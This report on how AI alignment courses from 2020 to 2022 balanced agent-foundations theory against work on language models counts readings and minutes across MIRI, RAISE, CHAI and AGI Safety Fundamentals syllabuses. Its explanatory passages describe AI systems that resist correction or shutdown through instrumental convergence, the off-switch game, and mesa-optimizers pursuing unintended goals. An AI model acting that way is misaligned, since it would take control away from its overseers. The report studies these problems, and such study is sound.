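# Language models and agent foundations in AI alignment curricula, 2020–2022

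## What were the two approaches, and how can a syllabus be weighed between them?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Between 2020 and 2022, people usually entered the field through reading groups, online courses, coding bootcamps and mentorship programmes. The organisers had a few weeks or months to introduce a literature scattered over papers and blog posts, so they had to choose which parts to cover.

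Much of the technical work in that literature fell into two groups. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal or real agent is, and people associate it chiefly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning advanced AI on the assumption that developers will build it with roughly today's machine-learning methods and no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Those methods produce large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, but also networks that sort photographs or play video games. Prosaic alignment therefore covers much more than language models, which complicates any count.

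### Agent foundations

In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the case for starting with theory. They argued that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its makers, because such a system may find strategies its makers never imagined. In their view, the makers also need a formal account of what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They drew a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned carefully that no mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody could run that search in full, but the idea gave later programmers a way to explain why a practical shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence.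 They granted that application came before theory in many fields, but thought this order too dangerous where mistakes could kill people.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the work. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Should the agent take only the opaque box, or both?

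Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. So the agent takes one. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The agent usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor usually foresees this choice.

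Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third rule, that the agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor's model of the agent runs through the same procedure, so their outputs match, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. An agent that reasons this way takes one box. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the puzzle merely rewards irrational people, and philosophers still disagree.

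The set-up looks contrived for a human, but less so for a computer program, which other people can copy, simulate or read line by line. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat the puzzle as one symptom of a more general difficulty, which they illustrate with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, pressing buttons and watching the screen, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may meet copies of herself there. Standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei. Their purest example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal that weighs every computable environment it might be in and that no computer could run. An AI system in the real world would be in Emmy's position, and the study of agents like her is called embedded agency. Demski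 and Garrabrant divide it into four problems.

*Decision theory* concerns what it means for such an agent to choose. The textbook method is to evaluate each action with a function from actions to outcomes and pick the best, but Emmy is part of the world she acts on and has no such function. Suppose she can tell from her own program that she will take a $10 note and leave a $5 note. The probability of any outcome given that she takes the $5 is the probability of both together divided by the probability that she takes the $5. This is 0/0, so the comparison that should have justified her choice is undefined.

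*Embedded world-models* concerns how an agent can reason about a world too large to fit inside the agent. The true world will not be among its hypotheses, so several guarantees of ordinary probability theory fail. The problem includes logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7. But probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, and a true mathematical statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays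 $1 if the statement is true, and the prices must never allow a trader with limited computing time and limited tolerance for loss to make unlimited profits. The price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" then settles near ten cents for large n, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits. The paper describes the algorithm as impractical.

*Robust delegation* is the problem of how an agent can build a more intelligent successor that it has good reason to trust. This includes how the successor could learn the agent's goals and how the agent could remain able to correct it. *Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. An agent that searches a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that also performs searches and has its own aims.

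Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four problems are heavily entangled. They also insist that they do not expect anyone to run the answers as code. They want to understand phenomena that will show up in the systems people do build.

### Prosaic alignment

Work on existing methods starts from problems in systems that already run. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 to predict the next token of text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-3 follow instructions by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward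 model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts.

The step from comparisons to a numerical reward rests on a simple formula, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives two candidates total rewards R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers candidate 1 is

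exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two candidates have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one leads by one unit, the chance that the person chooses it is about 73%, and a lead of two units raises this to about 88%. Chess ratings work similarly. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human judges sometimes make mistakes even when the better candidate is obvious.

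The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-size GPT-3. InstructGPT still made up facts and missed false premises in questions. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, which are narrower than human values.

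Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined single neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the connections between them. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and they could see in the connecting weights how the network builds these from simpler curve and line detectors. To check their explanation, they set weights by hand to match it, and the result behaved much like the original. Other neurons were harder to explain, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no obvious connection among the three.

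RLHF needs a person who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks where an unaided person can't do this. Richard Ngo compiled the syllabus of AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), an online reading course that began in 2021, and devoted a week of the 2022 version to the main proposals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts, gets AI help with the parts, and uses the combined result to train a better AI, which then helps with harder tasks. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question before a human judge, and a debater should lose if it makes a single false statement. Ngo thought these methods were less well tested than RLHF on existing problems, but that there were stronger reasons to expect them to work for much more capable systems.

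### The classical arguments

Before deep learning dominated the field, writers on AI risk had already made a case that depended very little on how AI would be built. One part of it is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach for an agent that someone has switched off or reprogrammed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed these shared aims as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Another part is the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good observed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve its own design could set off a feedback loop.

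These arguments need a category of their own, because researchers of both kinds took them as a reason to do their work. Soares and Fallenstein open their agent foundations agenda with them, and Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the sources of the worry that their work on Atari games and simulated robots was meant to address. Assigning Bostrom therefore doesn't show that a course favors either approach.

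### Five categories and four measures

The counts in the following sections sort what a course assigned into five categories.

| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Language-model | Items whose main system or experiment is a language model |
| General deep-learning | Items on aligning neural networks that are not specifically about language models |
| Agent foundations | Items on decision theory, logical uncertainty, embedded agency and closely related theory |
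| Classical arguments | Items making the older case for AI risk, such as instrumental convergence or the intelligence explosion |
| Governance and other | Items on policy, strategy, forecasting and careers, and machine-learning tutorials that do not deal with alignment |

An item's subject determines which row it goes in, regardless of the author's employer or the heading under which a course listed it. RLHF, interpretability and scalable oversight don't have their own rows, because each includes work on language models and work on other networks.

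The simplest measure of balance is the number of core readings, the items every participant was expected to read. This count gives a five-minute essay the same weight as a 35-minute paper, and the 2022 AGISF syllabus contains both. Counting assigned minutes, the reading time a syllabus lists for its core readings, corrects for this where organisers published those times. The times are the organisers' estimates, and mathematics listed at ten minutes can take one reader far longer than another. Where participants pick one item from a short list, the slot counts as one reading, with a range of minutes if the options differ in length.

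A third measure is whether an item is core, optional, or part of an elective track. A syllabus can list many readings on a subject that few participants go on to read. In the 2022 syllabus, the week that dealt with agent foundations had two core slots for it and five further readings, and Ngo told participants that further readings were not compulsory.

None of this works for programmes that assigned little reading. Bootcamps are more naturally measured by hours of practice, and mentorship programmes by the number of mentors or streams (groups of participants under one mentor or on one research agenda). Hours of practice and numbers of mentors can't be converted into minutes of reading, so no single score covers every kind of programme. Counting mentors also gives a mentor with one student the same weight as a mentor with six.

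The categories and counts are this reference's own, not the course organisers', and different category boundaries would give different totals. The counts cover only what organisers assigned, which may differ considerably from what participants read or learned.

### Hard cases

Four works show how much depends on where the lines fall.

RLHF was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which looked better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the agent against it. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. InstructGPT uses recognisably the same procedure, and Ngo's 2022 curriculum puts the two papers in the same week.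 This report classes the 2017 paper as general deep-learning, although readers in 2022 arguably met it mainly as InstructGPT's ancestor. If every method later applied to a language model counted as language-model work, the figures would show a shift towards language models years before it happened. Under this classification, three of that week's six core readings are about language models; counting the 2017 paper would make it four.

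*Zoom In*, an interpretability paper, doesn't count as a language-model reading either, because the network that Olah and colleagues analysed classifies images. They conjectured that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which if true would make their findings useful well beyond vision. But they called this claim speculative, and the paper's evidence comes from vision. A study of how GPT stores facts, which Ngo assigned in the same week, does count as a language-model reading.

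*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is harder to classify, because its authors' affiliation and its subject suggest different approaches. MIRI supported the research and announced the paper on its own site in *New paper* (2019). One co-author is Scott Garrabrant, who also co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI when Daniel Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021), though he had earlier been an intern at OpenAI under Paul Christiano.

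Training searches through possible settings of a network for one that scores well on an objective the programmers chose. The resulting network might itself carry out a search, guided by an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Outer alignment is the problem of getting the programmers' chosen objective to match what they actually want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the network's objective to match the chosen one. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training, so in a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects instead of the doors.

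Hubinger and colleagues' paper counts as general deep-learning because it poses the problem for machine learning as people practise it, with neural networks and gradient descent, and needs no theory of ideal agents. One could argue for counting it as agent foundations, since the problem is close to Demski and Garrabrant's subsystem alignment. Counting by affiliation would have credited MIRI's theoretical programme with one of the main sources of vocabulary for discussing risks from trained networks. The choice doesn't affect the core totals for the 2022 AGISF syllabus, because Ngo listed the paper only as further reading.

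One course classified the remaining case differently in 2022 and 2023. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, by Jesse Clifton, is a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. It draws on international relations and machine learning as well as game theory and decision theory. In 2022 Ngo assigned its first two sections, at 25 minutes, as a reading on AI governance. In the 2023 course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, "Agent foundations", lists the agenda among its main resources.

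Either label is defensible for the agenda as a whole, which includes a section on the foundations of rational agency. The two sections that Ngo assigned deal with how cooperation fails and with AI strategy, so they count here as governance and other. Categorizing by the course's headings instead would make agent foundations appear to gain a reading between 2022 and 2023 that participants already had. Counting Clifton's 25 minutes as agent foundations would also roughly double that category's core reading for 2022, which took 25 or 30 minutes depending on which blog post a participant picked.

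## What did newcomers study before 2021?

Before AGISF began in 2021, a newcomer to alignment could work through a reading list, apply for a workshop or try to join a university research group. MIRI had published a detailed plan of study, nearly all of it mathematics and agent foundations, but this was not necessarily how most people entered the field. MIRI's own workshops spent much of their time on other subjects, and students at the University of California, Berkeley were learning a different kind of alignment research.

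### MIRI's research guide

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares advised students who hoped to work at MIRI to start with set theory, computability, logic and probability, then choose one of six research topics and study it in depth. The books included Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, the opening chapters of E. T. Jaynes's book on probability, and Martin Peterson's textbook on decision theory. For game theory, Soares suggested a textbook by Steven Tadelis, which he said he hadn't read. He included machine learning as background, through Andrew Ng's online course, and listed optional subjects ranging from linear algebra to category theory. He suggested Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for readers who wanted to know why the work mattered.

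The six topics have 31 numbered readings between them. Ten are on decision theory and five on logical uncertainty. Four deal with how an agent inside the world could learn about it, and four with how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Value learning has four, as does corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let its makers correct it. None of the 31 is a study of a trained neural network. A few belong with the classical arguments, but nearly all the rest are agent foundations.

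One of them, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* by Barasz and colleagues, shows why Soares wanted people to learn so much logic. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise defects. This looks circular because each program's choice depends on the other's.

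Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circularity. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Given enough time to search, each program finds a proof and cooperates.

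Other readings dealt with agents' goals. Peter de Blanc asked what happens to those goals when an agent's theory of the world changes. An agent built to make diamonds might recognise them by looking for carbon atoms, which its first theory treats as basic. If it then adopts a theory in which atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find nothing labelled "carbon" and start searching for the true carbon. The designers would need a way for it to recognise that an atom with six protons is what it was looking for.

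Some people followed the plan. In *Book Review*, David set out to read and review each of the guide's books, and he thought Halmos good but too terse for a beginner. Others mixed the two traditions. One, who posted on the AI Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, wrote about textbooks on logic, topology and analysis, as well as *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*.

The guide is weaker evidence about 2020 than its place on MIRI's website suggests. In a March 2019 note, MIRI said that it had only lightly updated the text since 2015, and gave new advice. It advised people with a computer science background to apply to its workshops or for engineering jobs, which required no familiarity with its research. It advised people curious about the research to read *Embedded Agency* and a general field guide before returning to the links in MIRI's guide. For mathematical practice, it suggested Scott Garrabrant's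 exercises on fixed points, which are inputs that a function leaves unchanged. Fixed points matter for self-reference because an agent predicting its own choice needs a prediction that stays true after the agent takes it into account.

One MIRI researcher admitted having read almost none of the guide's textbooks and warned people against spending two years on the mathematics and then asking for a job.

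### The Summer Fellows Program

MIRI also taught people in person, through a free summer programme for mathematicians and programmers that it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The fifth edition took place in August 2019 at Bodega Bay, California, and lasted about two weeks.

MIRI (2019) listed four things the programme was meant to improve: participants' understanding of their own biases, their ability to notice gaps in arguments, their knowledge of the field (including the main disagreements among its leading figures), and their ability to do original research. Participants got an overview of CFAR's techniques and an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, then spent several days working on open questions with MIRI staff. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, which announced an 18-day edition, also lists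 applied rationality first among four skills.

The organisers aimed the two-week summer programme at people interested in the sub-problems of embedded agency, and gave it more mathematics than their other workshops. Agent foundations probably took up much of the research time, but the announcements list only aims, with no timetable or readings, so its share of the programme can't be determined from them.

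### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

From February 2018, MIRI and CFAR also ran shorter workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). They held roughly nine a year, each lasting four days with around 15 participants. The organisers paid for everything, including flights. MIRI's page *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a mixture of rationality training and topics related to AI risk, such as forecasting and different views on where the technical problems lie. The most recent workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic. As of 2023, MIRI was not planning any more.

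A participant with a research background in logic published a long account of one workshop. Most sessions lasted 70 minutes, and participants took them in small groups. Several taught CFAR's techniques, such as double crux, in which two people who disagree look for an underlying claim that would change both their minds. Participants were told to practise on a problem about AI or one in their own lives. Three sessions were devoted to circling, a group exercise in which people describe their feelings as they arise. Someone in the group asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI.

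The AI sessions the participant described were mostly about how likely advanced AI was and when it might arrive. In one talk, a MIRI staff member compared the computing power of brains and machines. By this estimate, existing supercomputers should already have been able to simulate a human, and the speaker asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. Another speaker explained why an attempt to simulate a tiny worm's nervous system had failed. Evening sessions, which anyone could offer, included category theory and Haskell programming.

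By the end, the participant still didn't know what anyone could concretely do about alignment. A staff member suggested reading the discussions on the Alignment Forum. The account doesn't mention any sessions on decision theory or logical uncertainty, but it doesn't list every session.

This account warrants caution. Its writer was applying for a MIRI internship at the time, didn't get it, and acknowledged that this had probably coloured the description. Staff replied that the writer had misunderstood several remarks but didn't dispute the general outline of the workshop.

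An organiser at CFAR said one reason its workshops spent so much time on rationality was that people who began to take superintelligent AI seriously often became disoriented. These people wondered whether they could still spend money on themselves, enjoy an afternoon with friends or follow ordinary moral rules. The workshops were meant to help them think about AI risk without losing their common sense. They were also partly a way to recruit for MIRI, and the organisers hoped that some participants would join other safety organisations.

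The AI content of AIRCS, MIRI's most frequent programme, seems to have been mainly forecasting and the classical case for AI risk, rather than decision theory.

### RAISE

People using MIRI's reading list had to work through the mathematics without a guide. RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) tried to give them an online course. Its founder was a Dutch undergraduate who had 10 to 15 spare hours a week and, by his own account, little technical understanding of AI safety. The early plan, *Road to AI Safety Excellence*, called for a grounding in mathematics and logic, and philosophical background from Bostrom and popular essays. It also invited volunteers to join a study group that summarised papers and talks.

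RAISE began with prerequisites, taking over a similar track that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built and then abandoned in 2015. From May 2018 it published a module every Friday, starting with basic logic. *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* described each module as a set of references to textbooks, and said that anyone who finished the track should be ready to understand most work in AI safety. That was optimistic, because the subjects were mostly set theory, computability and logic. In *AI Safety Prerequisites Course*, the team still hoped to add machine learning later.

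A contributor explained that agent foundations came first because experts had already produced good teaching material on machine learning for safety, while people who wanted to learn agent foundations had only an overview of the field and encouragement.

The rest of the course was broader. A prototype lesson introduced *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley about when a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose the machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the person decide, and the person knows which case is true, the action goes ahead only if it is good. The average is then 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the machine does best by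 letting the person choose whether to switch it off.

This result depends on the machine's uncertainty, because a machine that is sure the action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting. Stuart Russell, a co-author, conceded in *Progress Report* (2020) that a machine wrongly convinced that it knows what people want could still resist shutdown. Soares's guide covers the same problem under corrigibility, where the question is how to build an agent with no incentive to cause or prevent its off button being pressed.

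One of the two main tracks in RAISE's first full version covered iterated amplification, which the team adapted largely from Paul Christiano's blog posts. So although RAISE's prerequisites leaned heavily towards MIRI, its lessons also drew on research about learning from people and supervising machine-learning systems. *RAISE is launching their MVP* advised learners to set aside a full day a week for each track.

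The project closed in June 2019, after about two years. *RAISE post-mortem*, written by the founder, reports that more than 80 volunteers signed up but most didn't turn up consistently. The team started paying people instead, but for much of the time it could afford only about one full-time worker, and it never had more than two months' money. Production sped up after a move to a cheap shared residence in England, where the team grew to about four. Then a research organisation stopped its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, turned down an application. The funders liked the aim but didn't think the course was coming together well enough.

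In November 2021 RAISE's founder added a note comparing it with AGISF. He concluded that AGISF had the advantage mainly because its organisers used existing texts instead of writing their own, which let them concentrate on running the course. He was surprised that money, time and senior staff mattered less. Ngo said he used existing texts because he was copying the format of other university programmes and didn't have time to write much new material.

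The founder's explanation is plausible but a little too simple. RAISE had also reused textbooks and Christiano's posts, but its team had to do a lot of work to turn them into lessons on its own platform while still learning the subject. AGISF also had a technically experienced person to choose the readings, and its discussion groups let participants help one another with difficult texts.

Critics quoted in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE* had other doubts. One thought the team lacked research experience and so taught the obvious things instead of the useful ones. Another had the impression that RAISE was training people to become typical MIRI researchers, when MIRI needed unusually good ones. A third said mathematical knowledge was mostly not useful for alignment, even if mathematical thinking was, and that courses teaching it already existed. The last two critics objected to the choice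 of subject, so reusing existing texts would not have answered them.

### Berkeley and the Alignment Newsletter

The off-switch paper came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell directed at Berkeley. Its researchers wanted to replace AI systems that pursue a fixed objective with systems that are uncertain what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. By September 2020 the centre had about 25 PhD students, and six more joined that autumn, its largest intake yet.

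Students there learned alignment mostly by doing supervised research. They also had two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and could take graduate courses. The first of these courses, in 2016, was on human-compatible AI, and one in 2018 covered the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. In spring 2020, Russell taught *Foundations for Beneficial AI* with two philosophers and an economist, partly because a machine that serves many people must weigh their conflicting preferences. CHAI researchers also selected and mentored interns.

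Russell groups the centre's main work under 14 headings, none of which is a study of language models. The work includes papers on learning preferences from people's behaviour, robots that interact with people, and game-playing agents that fail against an unusual opponent. One heading is agent foundations work. Andrew Critch had begun extending the cooperation result described above to programs with limited computing power while at MIRI, and he took the proof through peer review at CHAI. Russell also lists the theory of embedded agency among the centre's future plans.

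People outside Berkeley could follow the field through the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started while a student at CHAI. Newcomers could use it to find out what alignment researchers were publishing without relying on MIRI's guide. By September 2020 it had a team of 12, editions in English and Mandarin, and more than 1,700 email subscribers. The team had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers on AI safety in a searchable spreadsheet. The subscriber count isn't comparable with workshop attendance, because a subscriber could skim an issue in a few minutes, while a workshop took four days.

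### How much did agent foundations dominate?

Agent foundations dominated MIRI's written plan of study and the prerequisites RAISE built around it. It was probably also prominent in the research days of the Summer Fellows Program. There is little sign that it dominated the AIRCS workshops, though MIRI helped run them, and it was a minor part of the work at CHAI. The claim that newcomers in 2020 mostly learned agent foundations is therefore too strong, even if limited to the programmes MIRI ran.

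The surviving study plans also make agent foundations look more common than it was, because people entering through machine learning had less need for a special syllabus. They could take an ordinary university course in machine learning and then join a research group. People interested in logical uncertainty had no such course, so MIRI wrote a guide and RAISE tried to improve on it. Other routes had no fixed subject. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, let its AI fellows judge which research was most valuable, and AI Safety Camp had newcomers work in teams on research projects.

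These routes overlapped. CHAI students and staff advised people who had attended AIRCS, and MIRI encouraged its readers to join local MIRIx discussion groups, where they could have met people with other interests. Someone might have read Halmos, attended AIRCS and then applied to work on reward learning, all within a year.

MIRI's public pages don't show how many people worked through the guide, how many attended each summer programme, or how the hours at AIRCS were divided. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a share of assigned minutes for 2020 to compare with the later AGISF syllabuses.

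It is clearer which topics newcomers studied than how much of their study went to each. Neither MIRI's 31 readings nor CHAI's 14 headings include a study of a language model, although OpenAI had already published GPT-3 when Russell's report appeared. A curriculum with even one week on language models would have been new compared with these two programmes.

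## How did the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus change?

AGISF gives the clearest year-to-year comparison, because Richard Ngo revised the same course several times and kept much of its outline. An early syllabus had one reading on agent foundations and none on language models. By late 2022, the syllabus had two on agent foundations and five on language models, although these seven took up about a ninth of the stated reading time.

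### From a reading group to a course

In November 2020 Ngo talked with organisers at EA Cambridge about the local AI safety scene. EA Cambridge is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The city's only regular AI safety activity at the time was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Some members knew a lot of machine learning and others knew none, and their reading had large gaps. Keen newcomers often came once and didn't return. Ngo offered to choose a set of readings that would take people through the field in order. He later said he had thought mainly about what would have helped his past self.

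The organisers tested the course from January to March 2021 with ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, each guided five of them through seven weeks of discussion. Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and EA Cambridge opened applications to anyone. The organisers expected about 50 applications for the summer and received more than 250, perhaps partly because many people were under lockdown. They accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators. About 120 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

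Cohorts interested in governance replaced the last three weeks with a short set of governance readings, so they missed the material on scalable oversight, interpretability and agent foundations. From January 2022, governance had its own full track. The comparisons below concern the technical track.

Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind and was not a full-time teacher. By the time Filan (2022) interviewed him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he was working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI.

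Reading made up roughly a third of the course. In the late-2022 version of *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo assigned about 10.75 hours of core readings and seven weekly discussions of an hour and a half each, or 10.5 hours in total, in groups of four to six. Participants then spent at least ten hours on a project of their choice. Ngo's suggestions included Scott Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises for people interested in agent foundations, and a search for unknown properties of GPT-3 for people who preferred experiments. Someone could spend as long on a language model during the project as on all the readings together, and a count of readings would leave out that time.

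### An early syllabus

An undated adaptation, the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, preserves an early version of the course. Its compiler gives EA Cambridge all the credit. It can't be an exact copy of the pilot syllabus, because one required reading, Andrew Critch's essay on disasters involving many AI systems, came out at the end of March 2021. The list also has eight weeks, while the pilot had seven. The compiler seems to have split one week on threat models into two, since both halves have the same introduction and exercises. But the list requires the essay *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, which a participant in the first round of 2021 also remembered as required reading.

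The syllabus has 21 required readings and doesn't give reading times. The one on agent foundations is the opening part of *Embedded Agency*. It appears in a week on "other paradigms", alongside an account of Chris Olah's views on AI safety and a paper on AI systems that keep producing new behaviour without a fixed end point. The classical arguments appear in two readings, Bostrom's paper on the goals of a superintelligent agent and an essay on the intelligence explosion. No required or optional reading is mainly about a language model.

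Most of the technical material was about machine learning in general. Participants read two parts of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, watched a lecture on training a system to imitate people, and read about the 2017 work on learning from human preferences. They also read a summary of assistance games, the Berkeley approach in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to work out. Another week covered scalable oversight. So AGISF was mainly a course in prosaic alignment from the start, before it had any readings on language models. The optional readings included a defence of MIRI's approach, Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*.

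### The counts

The next surviving syllabus dates from October 2021, when Ngo was preparing for the round that began in January 2022. The late-2022 version is the last copy before the 2023 redesign. Ngo edited the document between rounds, so that copy may not exactly match what any one cohort read.

| | Early 2021, from the adaptation | October 2021 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All core readings | 21 | 28 (725 minutes) | 35 (645–650 minutes) |
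| Agent foundations | 1 | 2 (55 minutes) | 2 (25–30 minutes) |
| Language-model | 0 | 2 (70 minutes) | 5 (45 minutes) |
| Classical arguments | 2 | 3 (75 minutes) | 3 (55 minutes) |
| General deep-learning, governance and other | 18 | 21 (525 minutes) | 25 (520 minutes) |

The table leaves out an optional introductory week on machine learning. Including it would add one language-model reading to the late 2022 syllabus, a ten-minute demonstration in which OpenAI's Codex model writes a simple game. The minutes also exclude one core item from each of the two later syllabuses because it has no stated time.

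Week 4 of the late-2022 syllabus, on learning from humans, shows how the counting works.

| Core reading | Minutes | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture on imitation learning | 20 | Governance and other, as a machine-learning tutorial |
| Learning from human preferences, blog post | 10 | General deep-learning |
| InstructGPT, blog post | 10 | Language-model |
| AI-written critiques, blog post | 10 | Language-model |
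| Red-teaming with language models, blog post | 10 | Language-model |
| Essay on inferring people's goals | 10 | General deep-learning |

These six readings total 70 minutes, 30 of them on language models. Ngo also told participants to read the full paper behind whichever of the four blog posts interested them most, but gave no reading time for it. The count excludes this paper because it covers the same work as one of the posts.

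Counted the same way, the seven weeks total 645 minutes (75 + 90 + 100 + 70 + 110 + 95 + 105), or 650 for a participant who chose the longest of the three agent foundations posts in week 7. The October 2021 weeks total 725 minutes (80 + 115 + 110 + 60 + 120 + 115 + 125).

Language models' share of the readings doubled between the two syllabuses, from 7% to 14%, but their share of the stated minutes fell from nearly 10% to 7%. Agent foundations fell on both measures, from 7% to 6% of the readings and from about 8% to a little over 4% of the minutes.

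A few readings could have been classified differently. In October 2021 Ngo assigned 25 minutes of Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith revisits some of the classical arguments, and counting his report with them would raise their total to 100 minutes. One of the three agent foundations posts in late 2022 could count as general deep learning, because it describes diagrams for working out what a reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to do. If it did, a participant who picked it would have had only one reading on agent foundations.

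### What changed between October 2021 and late 2022

Of the 28 core readings in October 2021, 19 remained in late 2022, some in a longer or shorter form. Nine were gone and 16 were new. The table gives their stated times in minutes in brackets.

| Subject | Left the core | Joined the core |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and forecasts | None | Essay on new behaviour in larger systems (5) |
| Goals and threats | Two parts of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (30 and 45); Carlsmith's report (25) | Experiments on goal misgeneralisation (25); Ngo on alignment and deep learning (25); essay on strange failures in machine learning (15); Ngo on controlling advanced AI (15) |
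| Learning from people | Learning to summarise (25); inverse reinforcement learning (no time given) | InstructGPT (10); AI-written critiques (10); red-teaming (10); essay on inferring goals (10) |
| Scalable oversight | None | A problem with debate (15) |
| Interpretability | Olah's views on AI safety (25) | Feature visualisation (20); essay by Olah (10); editing facts in GPT (10); chess concepts in AlphaZero (20) |
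| Agent foundations | *MIRI's Approach* (30) | A choice of three posts (10 or 15) |
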